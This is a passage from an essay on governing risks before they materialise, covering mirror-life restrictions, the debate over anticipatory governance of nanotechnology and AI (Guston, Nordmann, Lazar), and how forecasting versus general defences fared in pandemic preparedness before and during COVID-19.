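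Doubts about the danger also came up at the Japanese symposia. Chikara Furusawa, who studies the evolution of microbes, argued that mirror bacteria could not exchange genes with ordinary ones, so any that escaped without the ability to make some essential nutrients would adapt slowly. Most participants at one of the meetings saw no problem with creating mirror entities that people could control, such as fragile artificial cells. BBC Science Focus quotes John Glass, one of the 38 authors, as saying that "pretty much everyone agrees" that creating mirror life is a very bad idea. That somewhat overstates the agreement, although the fragile cells that the Japanese scientists had in mind are not his main worry.

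Some of the Japanese participants feared that rules would be hard to remove once governments adopted them, and cited the regulation of genetically modified organisms. The NIH did loosen its recombinant DNA guidelines, but it could do so because experiments had shown that the bacteria were fairly safe. A ban on mirror life would prevent researchers from gathering the most direct evidence that could justify lifting it, so it is important to keep the ban narrow and to decide in advance which indirect evidence would count towards lifting it.

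### Rules and funding in late 2026

By mid-September 2026 no government had passed a law banning the creation of mirror life, according to a Chinese news report, 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026). Most existing limits apply to funding. A United States Government (2026) policy of 20 July prohibits federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research, which makes a biological agent more harmful, and a footnote adds the creation of mirror organisms to that category. The policy was due to take effect in mid-November, according to Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026). The ban does not cover companies that use their own money, and the government acknowledges in the policy that stopping such work would require further legislation.

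Several American funders have also said they will not pay for research aimed at creating mirror life, according to *Danger in the mirror* in The Biologist. In September 2025, Germany's biological safety commission endorsed the recommendations in the *Science* article. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's March 2026 brief, *Mirror Life*, calls for international red lines to be set well before anyone can make a mirror organism. The Carnegie Endowment describes a working group that is preparing policy recommendations.

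The American policy covers much more than mirror organisms, which it addresses in a footnote, and most of the criticism concerns the rest. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long wanted stricter oversight of dangerous research, told reporters that the policy could be both too lax and too strict. 虎嗅网 reports that 40 projects suspended in 2025 remain on hold, about half of them related to tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. Scientists at Asilomar tried to match each precaution to a rough estimate of risk. A vague definition with heavy penalties can instead lead cautious universities to avoid harmless work that resembles the prohibited kind.

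The voluntary restraint on mirror life has held so far, according to Mint's *AI has gotten away without the self-restraints that scientists employ*, an opinion article from May 2026. The article credits five conditions: the scientists agreed that nobody could contain the harm, no commercial money had gone into the dangerous part of the work, the field was small, no country had staked its position on creating mirror life first, and the pioneers were willing to stop. These conditions could change. Kalra and colleagues warn that someone might still pursue mirror life because they reject the warnings, think they can control the risk or want a weapon. They recommend that the United States also plan countermeasures and resilience, but only as a limited fallback.

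## Nanotechnology and the dispute over anticipation

Scientists can describe how mirror life might do harm, even though it does not exist yet. The possible harms of nanotechnology were less clear in the early 2000s. Nanotechnology is the engineering of matter at the scale of nanometres, or millionths of a millimetre, where materials can behave differently than they do at larger scales. Governments were spending heavily on it, and its promoters expected it to transform medicine, energy supply and even the human body. Hardly any of these applications had reached the market, so anyone who wanted to prevent harmful effects had little to examine beyond what the promoters promised.

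A group of American social scientists responded with *anticipatory governance*, a set of methods for preparing people for several possible futures without predicting which one will happen. The philosopher Alfred Nordmann, of the Technical University of Darmstadt, agreed that people should prepare but doubted that imagining the future helps them do it. A similar argument has since begun about AI.

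### Heavy funding and few products

The US government launched its National Nanotechnology Initiative in 2000, and Congress passed a law about it in 2003. Guston (2010), in *The Anticipatory Governance of Emerging Technologies*, explains that the law required research on the social effects of nanotechnology, regular public input, and attention to social concerns within nanotechnology research itself. Fisher and Mahajan, in *Contradictory intent*, find an unresolved tension in the law between developing the technology quickly, to keep up with other countries, and taking social concerns seriously.

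Macnaghten's *Researching Technoscientific Concerns In-the-Making* cites a 2008 forecast that the nanotechnology market would exceed $4 trillion by 2015. Yet Guston conceded in 2010 that most of the nanotechnology then on sale showed little of the revolutionary potential that justified the investment. *Nanoethics as a Discipline*, published in The New Atlantis, contrasts nanoethics with bioethics, which began in earnest in the 1960s and could study medicine as doctors already practised it.

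Many people nevertheless wanted governments to act early. Bosso (2016) describes calls to deal with risks "upstream", during research, before any irreversible harm appeared. Research is the early stage in Collingridge's dilemma, when people can still change a technology but don't know what to change.

### Anticipation as a capacity

In 2005 the US National Science Foundation began funding a Center for Nanotechnology in Society at Arizona State University, where Guston worked. Barben, Fisher and colleagues set out the center's approach in *Anticipatory Governance of Nanotechnology* (2008), and Guston defended it in *Understanding 'anticipatory governance'* (2014). He defines anticipatory governance as a society-wide capacity to manage new technologies "while such management is still possible".

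Guston insists that anticipation is not prediction. In his slides *Anticipatory Governance* (2011), he derives the word from the Latin *ante*, "before", and *capere*, "to take", and links it to "capacity". The etymology is not evidence of what people do when they write scenarios, but it makes his aim clear. An exercise in anticipation succeeds if its participants respond better to whatever happens, including things that no scenario contained.

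Anticipation is harder to check than prediction. Anyone can compare a market forecast for 2015 with that year's sales figures. If a scenario never comes true, its author can reply that nobody expected it to, so a critic needs other evidence that the exercise was a waste of time.

Foresight was one of three kinds of work that the Arizona centre combined. Its researchers wrote short scenes about possible nanotechnologies, asked scientists to correct the technical mistakes, and gave the scenes to classes and other groups to discuss. *Negotiating Plausibility* (Selin, 2014) describes how the project then used people's preferences among the scenes to revise them. The scenes had to be plausible, but nobody had to estimate how probable they were.

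The centre's public engagement work included a National Citizens' Technology Forum in 2008, where ordinary people at six places across the United States deliberated about nanotechnology and human enhancement. The third part, which the centre called integration, had social scientists work alongside natural scientists. One project trained ten doctoral students to carry out twenty studies of this kind in laboratories in North America, Europe and East Asia. Barben and colleagues argue that the three kinds of work depend on one another because, for instance, the public needs scenarios to discuss and laboratory scientists need to know what the public values.

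### A workshop on early diagnosis

*The Future of Medical Diagnostics* (Selin, 2008) reports on one of the centre's workshops, about a table-top device that would scan small samples of blood, urine or saliva for signs of disease before a patient had any symptoms. The laboratory developing the device took part.

An example with invented numbers shows what such a workshop might reveal. Suppose that 100 in every 100,000 apparently healthy people have the early stages of a disease, and that the device detects 99% of them but also wrongly flags 5% of everyone else. It finds 99 real cases and raises 4,995 false alarms, so only about 2% of the people it flags are ill. If doctors use it only on a group in which 10% have the disease, that figure rises to about 69%. A laboratory can work this out early, without forecasting whether the device will ever go on sale. It may then look for more reliable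 signs of disease, or design the device for patients at high risk.

Guston reports that the workshop led the scientists to change the focus of their research. He also reports that scientists in the laboratory studies became more aware of the social side of their work and changed some of their practices. This is evidence that the exercises affected decisions, but it comes from the people who ran them. Guston doesn't say what the diagnostics researchers changed, or what they would have done without the workshop. The changes may also have been for the worse, and nobody has shown that any of them prevented a harm.

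### How an "if" becomes a "then"

Nordmann (2007), in *If and Then*, attacked what he called speculative ethics, in which people debate the rights and wrongs of technologies that may never exist. One of his examples runs roughly as follows:

1. If engineers could connect brains directly to machines, the machines might read people's thoughts.
2. Machines that read thoughts would threaten privacy.
3. So people need to deal with this threat to privacy now.

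The first two steps are about what would happen if the technology existed, and they may well be true. The third is about the present, and it follows only with a further premise about how likely the machines are or how much damage they could do. Nordmann thinks speakers tend to leave this premise out. In his words, "an imagined future overwhelms the present". He finds the same gap in claims about ageing. If scientists could make people immortal, withholding the treatment might amount to murder, and some enthusiasts therefore treat anyone who questions the research today as an accomplice.

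Nordmann also objects to extrapolations that make remote technologies look close. He quotes draft minutes from a workshop on implants that let paralysed people spell out words by concentrating. Patients had managed 2 bits a minute in 2002 and 40 bits, or about five letters, by the workshop some four years later. Assuming "a similar rate of progress", someone projected a speed close to natural speech by 2020.

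That phrase can mean very different things. If the speed rises by the same amount each year, it reaches about 170 bits, or roughly four words, a minute in 2020. If it multiplies by 20 every four years, it passes normal speech by about 2013 and exceeds 30,000 words a minute by 2020.

The outcome fell between these. In 2023 two American teams reported implants that turned paralysed people's attempts to speak into text at 62 and 78 words a minute, roughly half the speed of conversation. In 2025 researchers at Stanford decoded some sentences that people only imagined saying, and tested a mental password to stop the implant from decoding private thoughts. So the privacy problem arose, though only for a few volunteers with implants. It is unclear whether the earlier debates helped, because researchers could not test a safeguard until they had a working device.

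### Whether attention is scarce

Nordmann calls ethical concern a scarce resource. He argues that while ethicists debate immortality, they neglect deep-brain stimulation, in which implanted electrodes already alter patients' movements and moods. They also neglect new materials, although plastics changed the 20th century as much as almost any invention.

The Arizona centre's budget gives this some support. The National Science Foundation had considered giving about $13 million to a single centre but funded two instead, and Arizona State got $6.2 million. According to Guston, the centre then dropped its planned research themes on environmental health and safety and on equity, but kept those on privacy and human enhancement. The decision may have been reasonable, since scientists elsewhere were studying whether nanoparticles are toxic and the centre later took up equity again. Still, the centre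 had to choose, and it kept human enhancement while dropping work on a hazard that toxicologists could already test for.

Nordmann still wants ethicists to consider the future, but by asking why people today should accept a particular promise, how credible it is, and whether the technology would solve a problem that anyone has. He says the reasonable extrapolations are the ones that justify research already under way.

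Nordmann's list of questionable examples includes small diagnostic devices that reveal diseases nobody can treat. He suspects that the topic is popular because it flatters researchers by assuming they will succeed. But a laboratory in Arizona was trying to build such a device, so by Nordmann's own test its plans were a fair subject for debate, provided that the debate included whether the device would work.

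### Preparing without knowing the future

Nordmann later turned to anticipatory governance itself in *Responsible innovation, the art and craft of anticipation*. He accepts that it is always good to be prepared, but rejects the assumption that people prepare better the more they know about the future.

His example is a test in which physics students ran across a basketball court and tried to drop a ball so that it would bounce on a marked spot. They knew about inertia, but many let go directly over the spot, so the ball carried forwards and missed. A runner moving at 5 metres a second who drops a ball from a height of one metre has to let go about 2.3 metres before the spot. The students could have calculated this distance, but basketball players get it right without calculating.

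The example shows that knowing what will happen isn't enough, but not that people can do without such knowledge, since the players have learned from long practice how a ball behaves. Nordmann largely accepts this, and it leads to his main distinction.

Firefighters, pilots and learner drivers all train for surprises, such as a child who runs into the road after a ball. Nordmann describes these as surprises in the world as we know it. Similar events have happened before, so people can prepare from experience. He thinks it is incoherent to prepare in the same way for a world that a new technology has transformed, because the people in that world would have adjusted their values to the technology, and nobody today can know what those values will be. In his view, anyone who judges their technology by today's values is deciding on their behalf what is good for them. He adds that such exercises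 encourage the illusion that somebody can control history.

He counts rising sea levels as part of the world as we know it, because they continue a present trend, but he excludes mind-reading machines because they depended on breakthroughs that nobody had made when he wrote.

The argument about values is strong for something like privacy, where people's expectations may change with the technology, but much weaker for physical harm, since people in a transformed world will presumably still want to avoid cancer. Some harms fit neither side of the distinction. CFCs did not change anyone's values, and the chemistry of ozone was the same in 1930 as in 1974, but no harm like it had happened before, so training based on past surprises would not have covered it. Long-term monitoring did help, and Nordmann recommends it too, along with adaptable institutions and the study of how earlier forecasts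 went wrong.

Nordmann also argues that imagining the future can stop people from noticing the present. His example is fracking, in which companies force fluid into rock to release oil or gas. He says this old idea surprised policymakers and technology assessors because they expected the future of energy to come from the latest science, but he gives no evidence that this was why they missed it. Changes in drilling methods and energy prices may have surprised people who had never seen a scenario, and a good scenario exercise could have included the revival of an old technique. Still, a research centre set up to study emerging technologies has an incentive to look for new ones.

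### Replies to Nordmann

In his best-known reply, which Nordmann quotes, Guston (2013) fears that an "ethical ostrich" who hides from the future to concentrate on the present may help existing injustices continue. In *The Pumpkin or the Tiger*, Guston (2012) takes up Polanyi's comparison of science to a jigsaw puzzle and imagines that whatever the finished puzzle shows becomes real. Polanyi thought that society could do nothing but carry on until the picture was complete. If the picture might be a tiger, however, the people assembling it have good reason to think about tigers before they place the last piece. Guston contrasts Polanyi with the chemist Frederick Soddy, who had argued decades earlier that scientists should redirect all their work once a danger becomes apparent.

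In 2008, the philosopher Rebecca Roache answered Nordmann's first paper. She called the issue of speculation a red herring, arguing that ethicists should work on whatever does the most good, whether it is current or remote. An unlikely outcome can deserve more attention than a likely one if it is bad enough, as opponents of mirror life also argue. Roache added that a ban on speculation would leave scientists without ethical guidance on where their research might lead.

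Her reply identifies a gap in Nordmann's argument, since he often moves from "improbable" to "not worth our attention". But her reply holds only if somebody can estimate roughly how likely the outcome is. For a technology that may never exist, that estimate is often a guess, and a vivid story can easily inflate it. Nordmann answers that he doesn't object to thought experiments as long as nobody treats them as preparation for what is coming. For example, a philosopher can ask whether people would want to live forever without suggesting that they will soon be able to.

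That concession partly answers another defence of speculation. *Dirty Hands, Speculative Minds, and Smart Machines*, a 2011 paper mainly about computing, argues that speculation lets people raise questions and notice values they would otherwise miss. A thought experiment can also do this without predicting what will happen.

More recent defenders of anticipatory governance say that Nordmann defines anticipation too narrowly. People can use a picture of the future to forecast events, plan a route to a chosen goal, explore several alternatives, or examine the assumptions behind somebody else's picture. His criticism applies most strongly to forecasting, which Guston also rejects, and somewhat to planning towards a fixed goal. But a group that explores several incompatible scenarios is less likely to treat any of them as inevitable, and Nordmann himself recommends examining the assumptions behind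 other people's visions.

Neither side trusts predictions of what a new technology will do to society. Both want people to question the promises that researchers and companies make, and both want institutions that can adapt. They still disagree about whether a group that rehearses imagined futures ends up better prepared or just more attached to those futures.

Whether anticipation can be kept distinct from prediction is partly a question of fact, and the evidence is thin. *The Anticipatory Governance of Sustainable Futures* (Muiderman, 2022) examined how people use scenarios and similar methods in climate and food policy, mainly in West Africa, South and Southeast Asia, and Central America. Most practitioners combined several ideas of the future, including open-ended ones. But the resulting policies were rather technocratic and oriented towards prediction, and organisers often fitted participants'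 visions into existing policy frameworks without questioning those frameworks. This suggests that the distinction is harder to maintain in policy than in the workshops that precede it, though exercises about sustainability are limited evidence about laboratories.

This has not made the approach less popular. *Discovery as public infrastructure*, an October 2026 article on science policy, recommends starting anticipatory governance of AI, biotechnology and quantum technologies before anyone deploys them. Some governments also write scenarios to plan for AI.

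### The argument returns with AI

AI was already one of Nordmann's examples in 2007. The year before, the philosopher Nick Bostrom had argued that people should consider the possibility of human-level AI by 2050 because nobody could rule it out. Nordmann objected that people shouldn't take something seriously just because nobody has proved it impossible. His logic was right, but people who applied his standard would have set AI aside along with immortality and molecular manufacturing (building goods molecule by molecule). AI has since advanced much further than either.

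In *Anticipatory AI Ethics* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the philosopher Seth Lazar points out that critics of AI ethicists now make almost the same complaints that Nordmann made about nanotechnology. Lazar considers anticipation especially useful under four conditions:

1. The technology is advancing rapidly.
2. A discovery could spread through society soon after researchers make it.
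3. The possible outcomes range from very good to very bad.
4. People have some means of influencing the outcome in advance.

Lazar thinks AI clearly meets all of these except the second, which he calls contentious. In its favour, he notes that the search method that Google's founders devised took about five years to reach hundreds of millions of people, while by 2010 new research could reach Facebook's 700 million users within months. Companies can now put a new AI model into existing software with an ordinary update.

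Nanotechnology in 2005 met the conditions less well. Products were slow to appear, and Lazar doubts that ethicists could do much to shape them. Nordmann could therefore have been largely right about nanotechnology even if the same advice is wrong for AI. But applying the conditions requires a rough forecast, particularly of how bad the consequences could be. A chemist who applied them to CFCs in 1930 would have seen no reason to expect a very bad outcome.

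Lazar proposes that ethicists avoid wild speculation by staying within a "technological horizon", the possible worlds that people can understand reasonably well from what they know about present AI systems and institutions. Within it, he would look for particular features of a technology that make good or bad outcomes more likely, rather than try to predict its overall effect. For example, AI agents that act for their users could further concentrate power, because they will enter an economy in which a few large platforms already have a great deal of it. This is a conditional claim about a hazard that people could still prevent.

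Lazar's horizon is close to Nordmann's line between the known world and a transformed one. Lazar differs mainly in how much he places on the near side, and in denying that work on future risks must take attention from present ones. He says that whether it does is an empirical question. Arizona State's budget suggests that money, at least, can be scarce within a single centre.

### Did early warnings reduce algorithmic discrimination?

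Lazar's main example of success is the effort to limit discrimination by machine learning, which companies and governments use to help decide matters such as who gets a loan. He argues that the harm so far has been smaller than readers of the research might have feared. He credits researchers who showed early on that careless use would produce biased decisions, proposed remedies and opposed the worst systems.

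The small amount of harm, if it is small, doesn't establish this by itself. The warnings may have worked, or the fears may have been exaggerated, and the same two explanations are possible for the clean record after Asilomar. Much of the harm may also go unnoticed, because people who are unfairly refused a loan by an algorithm rarely find out why. Lazar acknowledges that wrongful arrests severely harm the people arrested, and adds that it is worse for a million people to suffer a wrong than for eight. He is right, but the comparison supports his argument only if somebody can count the victims.

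Lazar's examples also fit the claim imperfectly. He mentions racist labels in Google's photo software, offensive search results for "black girls", and facial recognition that worked better on some groups than others. In each case, people found the fault in a system already in use, and its makers then improved it. Lazar allows for this by saying that researchers intervened in advance "or at least early", but these cases are better evidence for monitoring and quick correction than for anticipation.

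There is fairly good evidence that exposing the faults made a difference. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three companies' software for guessing a person's sex from a photograph, and found that it made by far the most mistakes with darker-skinned women. When Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test the following year, the three companies had cut their error rates for these women by 18 to 30 percentage points. Two companies outside the first test got 22% and 31% of them wrong. The comparison is small, and those two companies might have been worse all along, but it suggests that public criticism brought improvements that would otherwise have come later.

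### How far ahead the horizon lies

Lazar also asks whether ethicists can usefully prepare for what he calls transformative AI, which would rapidly change nearly every part of society. He would like them to draft something like standard operating procedures that people could adapt quickly once they knew more. He thinks this is possible because such systems will probably resemble today's, come from the same companies and arrive in a world whose main institutions are still familiar.

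That is a reasonable basis for thinking about the first effects. But if the technology transforms society, it will soon change the institutions that Lazar takes as given, and later effects will depend on whatever replaces them. The further ahead anyone looks, the harder it is to answer Nordmann's objection that nobody can know a transformed world or the people who live in it.

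## Pandemics as a test of general defences against forecasts

There is little evidence on whether anticipation prepares people for new technologies, but plenty on whether it prepares them for pandemics. Although a new virus is not a technology, governments that fear one also have to choose between forecasting which danger will come and building defences that would help against many. Scientists have debated that choice in more detail for pandemics than for any technology, and in 2020 COVID-19 tested the defences of nearly every country at once.

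### A catalogue of animal viruses

In 2009 the US Agency for International Development (USAID) started the PREDICT project to find dangerous animal viruses before they spread among people. Over the next ten years, its teams took samples from animals and people in more than 30 countries. Laboratories then searched the samples for new viruses from families known to include some that infect people.

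The PREDICT project cost $207 million, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Government cuts research program for emerging diseases*. The UC Davis One Health Institute, which led the work, lists 949 new viruses in *PREDICT*. That comes to about $218,000 per virus, although the money also helped train more than 6,800 people and improve over 60 laboratories.

Aatresh and Lipsitch (2025), in *What is the relationship between viral prospecting in animals and medical countermeasure development?*, examined what such catalogues achieve. PREDICT collected more than 500,000 samples and found one new species known to cause disease in people, which its researchers discovered while helping to investigate an outbreak that had already begun. Scientists have barely studied most of the other viruses, which may be dangerous, but nobody has shown that they are. The Week's *Program ended by Trump administration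 last year helped labs detect viruses* therefore overstated the evidence in reporting that PREDICT had identified 1,200 viruses able to cause pandemics.

Carlson (2020), in *From PREDICT to prevention, one pandemic later*, points out that the pandemic began only a few weeks after PREDICT's second term ended in September 2019. Extending the project would probably not have prevented the pandemic. In ten years, PREDICT had found more than 160 new coronaviruses, but not SARS-CoV-2, which causes COVID-19.

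PREDICT set out to forecast threats, but it may have done most of its good as a general defence, through its laboratories rather than its list of viruses. According to UC Davis One Health Institute's *PREDICT COVID Outbreak Response Activities*, the network found early cases of COVID-19 in several countries using tests that detect many related viruses. This is the project's own account, but it is plausible, because a trained technician with a broad test can find a virus that nobody has listed.

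### Surveillance or prediction

In 2018 a group that included leaders of PREDICT proposed a much larger successor, the Global Virome Project, which would spend $1.2 billion over ten years cataloguing animal viruses. Published estimates of how many unknown viruses could infect people range from about 10,000 to more than 600,000.

Three biologists, Edward Holmes, Andrew Rambaut and Kristian Andersen, objected in *Nature* that June. In the extracts in KFF's *Disease Outbreak Prevention Funding Should Go Toward Human Surveillance*, they accept that broad surveys would teach scientists how viruses evolve, but expect them to be "of little practical value" against outbreaks. They argue that sequencing animal viruses cannot show when or where the next outbreak will start. They wanted to spend the money on constant surveillance of people, with equipment and trained staff in both rich and poor countries,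 so that scientists could combine genetic and clinical data within days of an outbreak. They were aiming for timely detection, which was also the weak point in the case of CFCs.

Surveillance still requires a rough forecast of where viruses will cross into humans, but not of which virus will do so. Wille, Geoghegan and Holmes (2021), in *How accurately can we assess zoonotic risk?*, would concentrate surveillance on people who hunt wild animals, live near bat roosts, or work in abattoirs, in live animal markets, or on poultry or pig farms.

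Wille and colleagues also argue that the data are too poor to rank animal viruses by risk. They note that about 90% of known fish viruses caused disease in fish in 2008, but by 2020 the figure was below 20%, probably because researchers had begun sampling healthy fish. Records of viruses in birds and mammals are similarly biased towards those that make people or farm animals ill. One risk study used 66 bird viruses, about 14% of those known. SpillOver, a public ranking tool, placed one coronavirus 21st when scientists had only fragments of its genetic sequence, all from a single study.

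### What the risk models can forecast

Researchers who build such models accept some of this criticism. Carlson, Farrell and colleagues (2021), in *The future of zoonotic risk prediction*, agree that nobody can predict an individual outbreak, but argue that outbreaks follow predictable patterns. For example, a 2017 study forecast that most undiscovered relatives of the original SARS virus would turn up in southern China and Southeast Asia, and linked wildlife markets to higher rates of coronavirus infection in bats. Carlson and colleagues call these predictions "reasonably prescient", given where they think SARS-CoV-2 probably came from. The forecast came more than two years before the pandemic but did not prevent it.

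Computer models can estimate from a virus's genetic sequence whether it could infect people. Mollentze, Babayan and Streicker (2021), in *Identifying and prioritizing potential human-infecting viruses from their genome sequences*, tested such a model on 861 virus species. Given one virus that infects people and one that doesn't, it would rank the first as riskier about 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. That could help a laboratory decide which viruses to study first. Ladner (2021), in a commentary on the model titled *Genomic signatures for predicting the zoonotic potential of novel viruses*, claims only this benefit, and compares the task to getting to know the "field of contenders".

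A virus that can infect people may still do them no harm. *Infectome Landscape of Rodents and Shrews in Guangdong Province Reveals Diverse Pathogens* (2026) used a similar tool on viruses from wild animals in southern China, and a new anellovirus came out as the most likely to infect people. By one estimate, more than 90% of people already carry anelloviruses, which mostly cause no disease.

Carlson and colleagues concede that finding a risky virus is unlikely to lead to an effective response by itself. There are thousands of candidates, and governments already struggle to monitor the few that experts fear most. They suggest protecting people from the animals that carry the viruses instead. The Indian fruit bat carries the deadly Nipah virus and more than 50 others, so keeping people away from the bats may protect them from viruses that nobody has studied. This general measure requires a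 forecast only about the bat.

Fonseca and Morel (2023), in *Relevance of national, regional and global virome projects on pandemics prediction, prevention, and control*, go further and call the 2018 argument for surveillance outdated. Of 243 papers that cite the Global Virome Project's founding articles, they classify 96 as supporting the project and 13 as opposing it. Morel helped to propose the project. The tally is weak evidence for it because a paper could be classified as supportive for stressing the importance of surveillance, which Holmes, Rambaut and Andersen wanted to fund.

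Fonseca and Morel also compare the project's $1.2 billion cost with an estimated $16 trillion in losses from COVID-19. On these figures, the project would be worthwhile if it reduced the losses from one such pandemic by 0.01%. But the same is true of any other measure that costs as much, including surveillance and vaccine research, so the comparison doesn't show which to choose.

Collecting viruses can be dangerous, because researchers may catch one from an animal or let one escape from a laboratory. USAID began a $125 million successor to PREDICT in October 2021. White House officials advised the agency to stop, and by July 2023 it had decided to do so, according to BMJ Group's *Move follows concerns that the $125 million dollar project could inadvertently ignite a pandemic*. Nobody has established whether COVID-19 began with a research accident or with an infected animal. *Virus Field Research*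 (2024), by the US Congress's audit office, GAO, found that experts still considered fieldwork useful for predicting and responding to outbreaks, and suggested that research proposals include a risk assessment.

### Whether early discovery leads to vaccines

Supporters of virus hunting have often said it would give vaccine developers a head start. Aatresh and Lipsitch tested this claim against history. Of roughly 250 viruses known to infect humans, they found 11 that scientists had isolated from animals or insects before the first recorded human outbreak. Three of these later caused major outbreaks: monkeypox, Zika and Rift Valley fever. Scientists found Zika in 1947, but in 2025 there was still no licensed human vaccine against either Zika or Rift Valley fever. The vaccines used against monkeypox were developed for smallpox.

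New viruses were also a smaller part of the problem than the argument for prospecting implies. The World Health Organization declared seven international health emergencies between 2009 and 2022. Only two, the 2009 influenza pandemic and COVID-19, involved new viruses, and both belonged to families that scientists had studied extensively.

Lowen, Runstadler and Lakdawala (2026) reply in *The value of virological research in wildlife* that judging this research by the number of licensed vaccines is like judging an exercise programme by its Olympic medals. A vaccine can take many years and fail for reasons unrelated to the discovery of the virus. Research on wildlife can help sooner, for instance by showing which bat colonies carry Marburg virus, so that officials can warn people nearby.

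In *Reply to Lowen et al.*, Lipsitch and Aatresh (2026) answer that supporters of prospecting promised vaccines, so it is fair to test that promise. They add that they were criticising the cataloguing of new viruses, not the monitoring of known ones. Lowen and colleagues themselves say that simple cataloguing probably has little direct benefit for public health. The remaining disagreement is mainly about how much to spend on open-ended research.

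### A vaccine method for a family of viruses

Vaccine researchers can prepare for an undiscovered virus if they already know some of its relatives. Barney Graham and Nancy Sullivan of the US National Institutes of Health described this strategy in 2018. Researchers choose one or two members of each virus family as prototypes and learn which part of each virus a vaccine should imitate. They then test a vaccine against the prototype for safety and dose. When a relative of the prototype begins to spread, they adapt that vaccine's design instead of starting again.

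Coronaviruses enter cells using a protein called the spike, which changes shape in the process. Antibodies that recognise the original shape block infection best, but a spike made in the laboratory tends to change into the later shape. After SARS broke out in 2002–03 and the related disease MERS appeared in 2012, several laboratories studied this problem. In 2017 a team that included Graham reported that two small changes to the MERS spike held it in its original shape.

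On 11 January 2020 Holmes posted the genetic sequence of the new coronavirus online for a Chinese colleague, on a website that Rambaut ran. Within days Graham's institute and the company Moderna had designed a vaccine with the same two changes. It used messenger RNA (mRNA), which carries instructions for the body's cells to make the spike, so Moderna could start from the sequence without growing the virus. The first volunteer received the vaccine on 16 March, 65 days after the sequence appeared, compared with about 20 months for an earlier SARS vaccine. American regulators authorised Moderna's vaccine on 18 December 2020.

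Earlier coronavirus research accounts for only part of the time saved. Governments also paid for factories before they knew whether the vaccines worked, companies ran stages of testing in parallel, and infections were so common that large trials gave results within months. But without the earlier research, scientists would have had to solve the problem of the spike protein during the pandemic.

This strategy still needs a forecast of which virus families are worth studying. The number of options is manageable, since by one classification 26 families contain a virus that infects humans, compared with thousands or hundreds of thousands of unknown viruses. According to Aatresh and Lipsitch, regulators have approved a vaccine against at least one member of 16 of these families, up from 14 before 2020. Coronaviruses were not among those 14. This supports the weak claim for preparedness, that a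 rough forecast can be enough.

Even a forecast this rough can be wrong. Before 2002 doctors knew human coronaviruses mainly as a cause of colds, so someone choosing virus families by the severity of their known diseases might well have left coronaviruses out. Researchers studied the spike protein because SARS and MERS had already killed people. Choosing the right family also doesn't guarantee a vaccine. Scientists have studied the family that includes HIV for decades and still have no HIV vaccine.

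### Britain's plan for influenza

Influenza topped the British government's risk register from 2008 to 2020 (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, 2026). This was a reasonable forecast, since influenza had caused pandemics in 1918, 1957, 1968 and 2009.

The 2017 edition of the public register also covered new infectious diseases, but expected them to do far less harm than pandemic influenza. It said that an influenza pandemic might make half the population ill and kill between 20,000 and 750,000 people, whereas a new disease might make several thousand ill and kill up to 100. COVID-19, a new disease, killed more than 200,000 people in Britain, which was within the register's range for influenza but far above its estimate for a new disease.

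The UK Covid-19 Inquiry, chaired by the former judge Heather Hallett, concluded in its first report in July 2024 that the country had "prepared for the wrong pandemic". The main plan dated from 2011 and assumed that nobody could stop a new influenza virus from spreading, so it concentrated on treating the sick and keeping services running. The government expected to adapt the plan to other diseases such as SARS but had not worked out how. When COVID-19 arrived, Britain had no system for testing and tracing people on a large scale. Officials had hardly considered lockdowns, and the government soon abandoned the plan.

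According to Mengesha and colleagues, the preparations also did not allow for people spreading the virus without symptoms. Suppose each infected person infects three others, and 40% of those infections come from people who have no symptoms at the time. Even if everyone isolates as soon as they feel ill, each case still leads to 1.2 more, and the epidemic keeps growing. If the figure were 5%, each case would lead to only 0.15 more, and the epidemic would soon die out. Isolating the sick is therefore a less general defence than it looks, because it works only against diseases that people spread mainly while they have symptoms.

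The stockpiles showed a similar difference. Britain had bought large amounts of antiviral drugs for influenza, which were useless against a coronavirus. It had also stockpiled masks and gloves, which helped, although it had too few of them and no gowns.

The wrong forecast explains only part of the failure. In February 2016 health officials rehearsed an outbreak of MERS, a coronavirus disease, and discussed quarantine and contact tracing, but the government didn't then build a large tracing system. Later that year a much bigger exercise, Cygnus, found that Britain could not cope with a severe influenza pandemic, even though influenza was what it expected. By June 2020 the government had fully acted on only 8 of the exercise's 22 lessons.

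South Korea had tests and contact tracers ready much sooner. It had strengthened both after a 2015 MERS outbreak that killed 38 people there. But South Korea had also planned around a particular disease, and was lucky that the next one resembled it. *An ounce of pandemic prevention is worth a pound of cure* (2022), an editorial in *The Lancet Microbe*, warns against preparing for the last pandemic in this way and against very specific plans.

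The Inquiry recommended that the government assess a wider range of scenarios and hold a national pandemic exercise at least every three years. More scenarios will help only if they differ in ways that affect the response, but most of the scenarios in one American set were about terrorism. For pandemics, an obvious choice is to vary how the disease spreads, whether people pass it on before they feel ill, and which age groups it kills.

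### Whether prepared countries did better

In October 2019 three organisations, including the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, published the Global Health Security Index. It scored 195 countries on how well they could prevent, detect and respond to outbreaks. The United States came first with 83.5 points out of 100, and the United Kingdom second with 77.9. Both then lost a larger share of their people to COVID-19 than many countries with lower scores.

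Early studies found no sign that a high score had helped. Enoch Abbey and colleagues compared 36 rich countries in 2020 and found that the index did not predict how well they had responded. Tess Aitken and colleagues reported that year that it did predict the burden of COVID-19, but "in the opposite direction".

These comparisons relied on reported cases and deaths, which are misleading because countries with high scores tend to have older populations and better records. Suppose the virus kills 5% of infected people over 65 and 0.1% of everyone else. If a fifth of one country's people are over 65, and infections are spread evenly across ages, about 1.1% of infections will be fatal. In a country where only 4% are over 65, the figure will be about 0.3%. If the younger country also records only one death in four, the older country's reported death rate will be about 15 times as high, even if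 both responded equally well.

Later studies corrected for age and under-reporting but disagreed. In *The Lancet* in February 2022, researchers analysing 177 countries estimated the true number of infections, adjusted the death rate among infected people for age, and still found no meaningful link with the index or with other preparedness scores. Trust seemed to matter more. The researchers calculated that if people in every country trusted one another at least as much as Danes do, there might have been 40% fewer infections worldwide. The equivalent figure for trust in government was 13%. Both figures assume that trust itself reduced infections, which a comparison between countries cannot establish.

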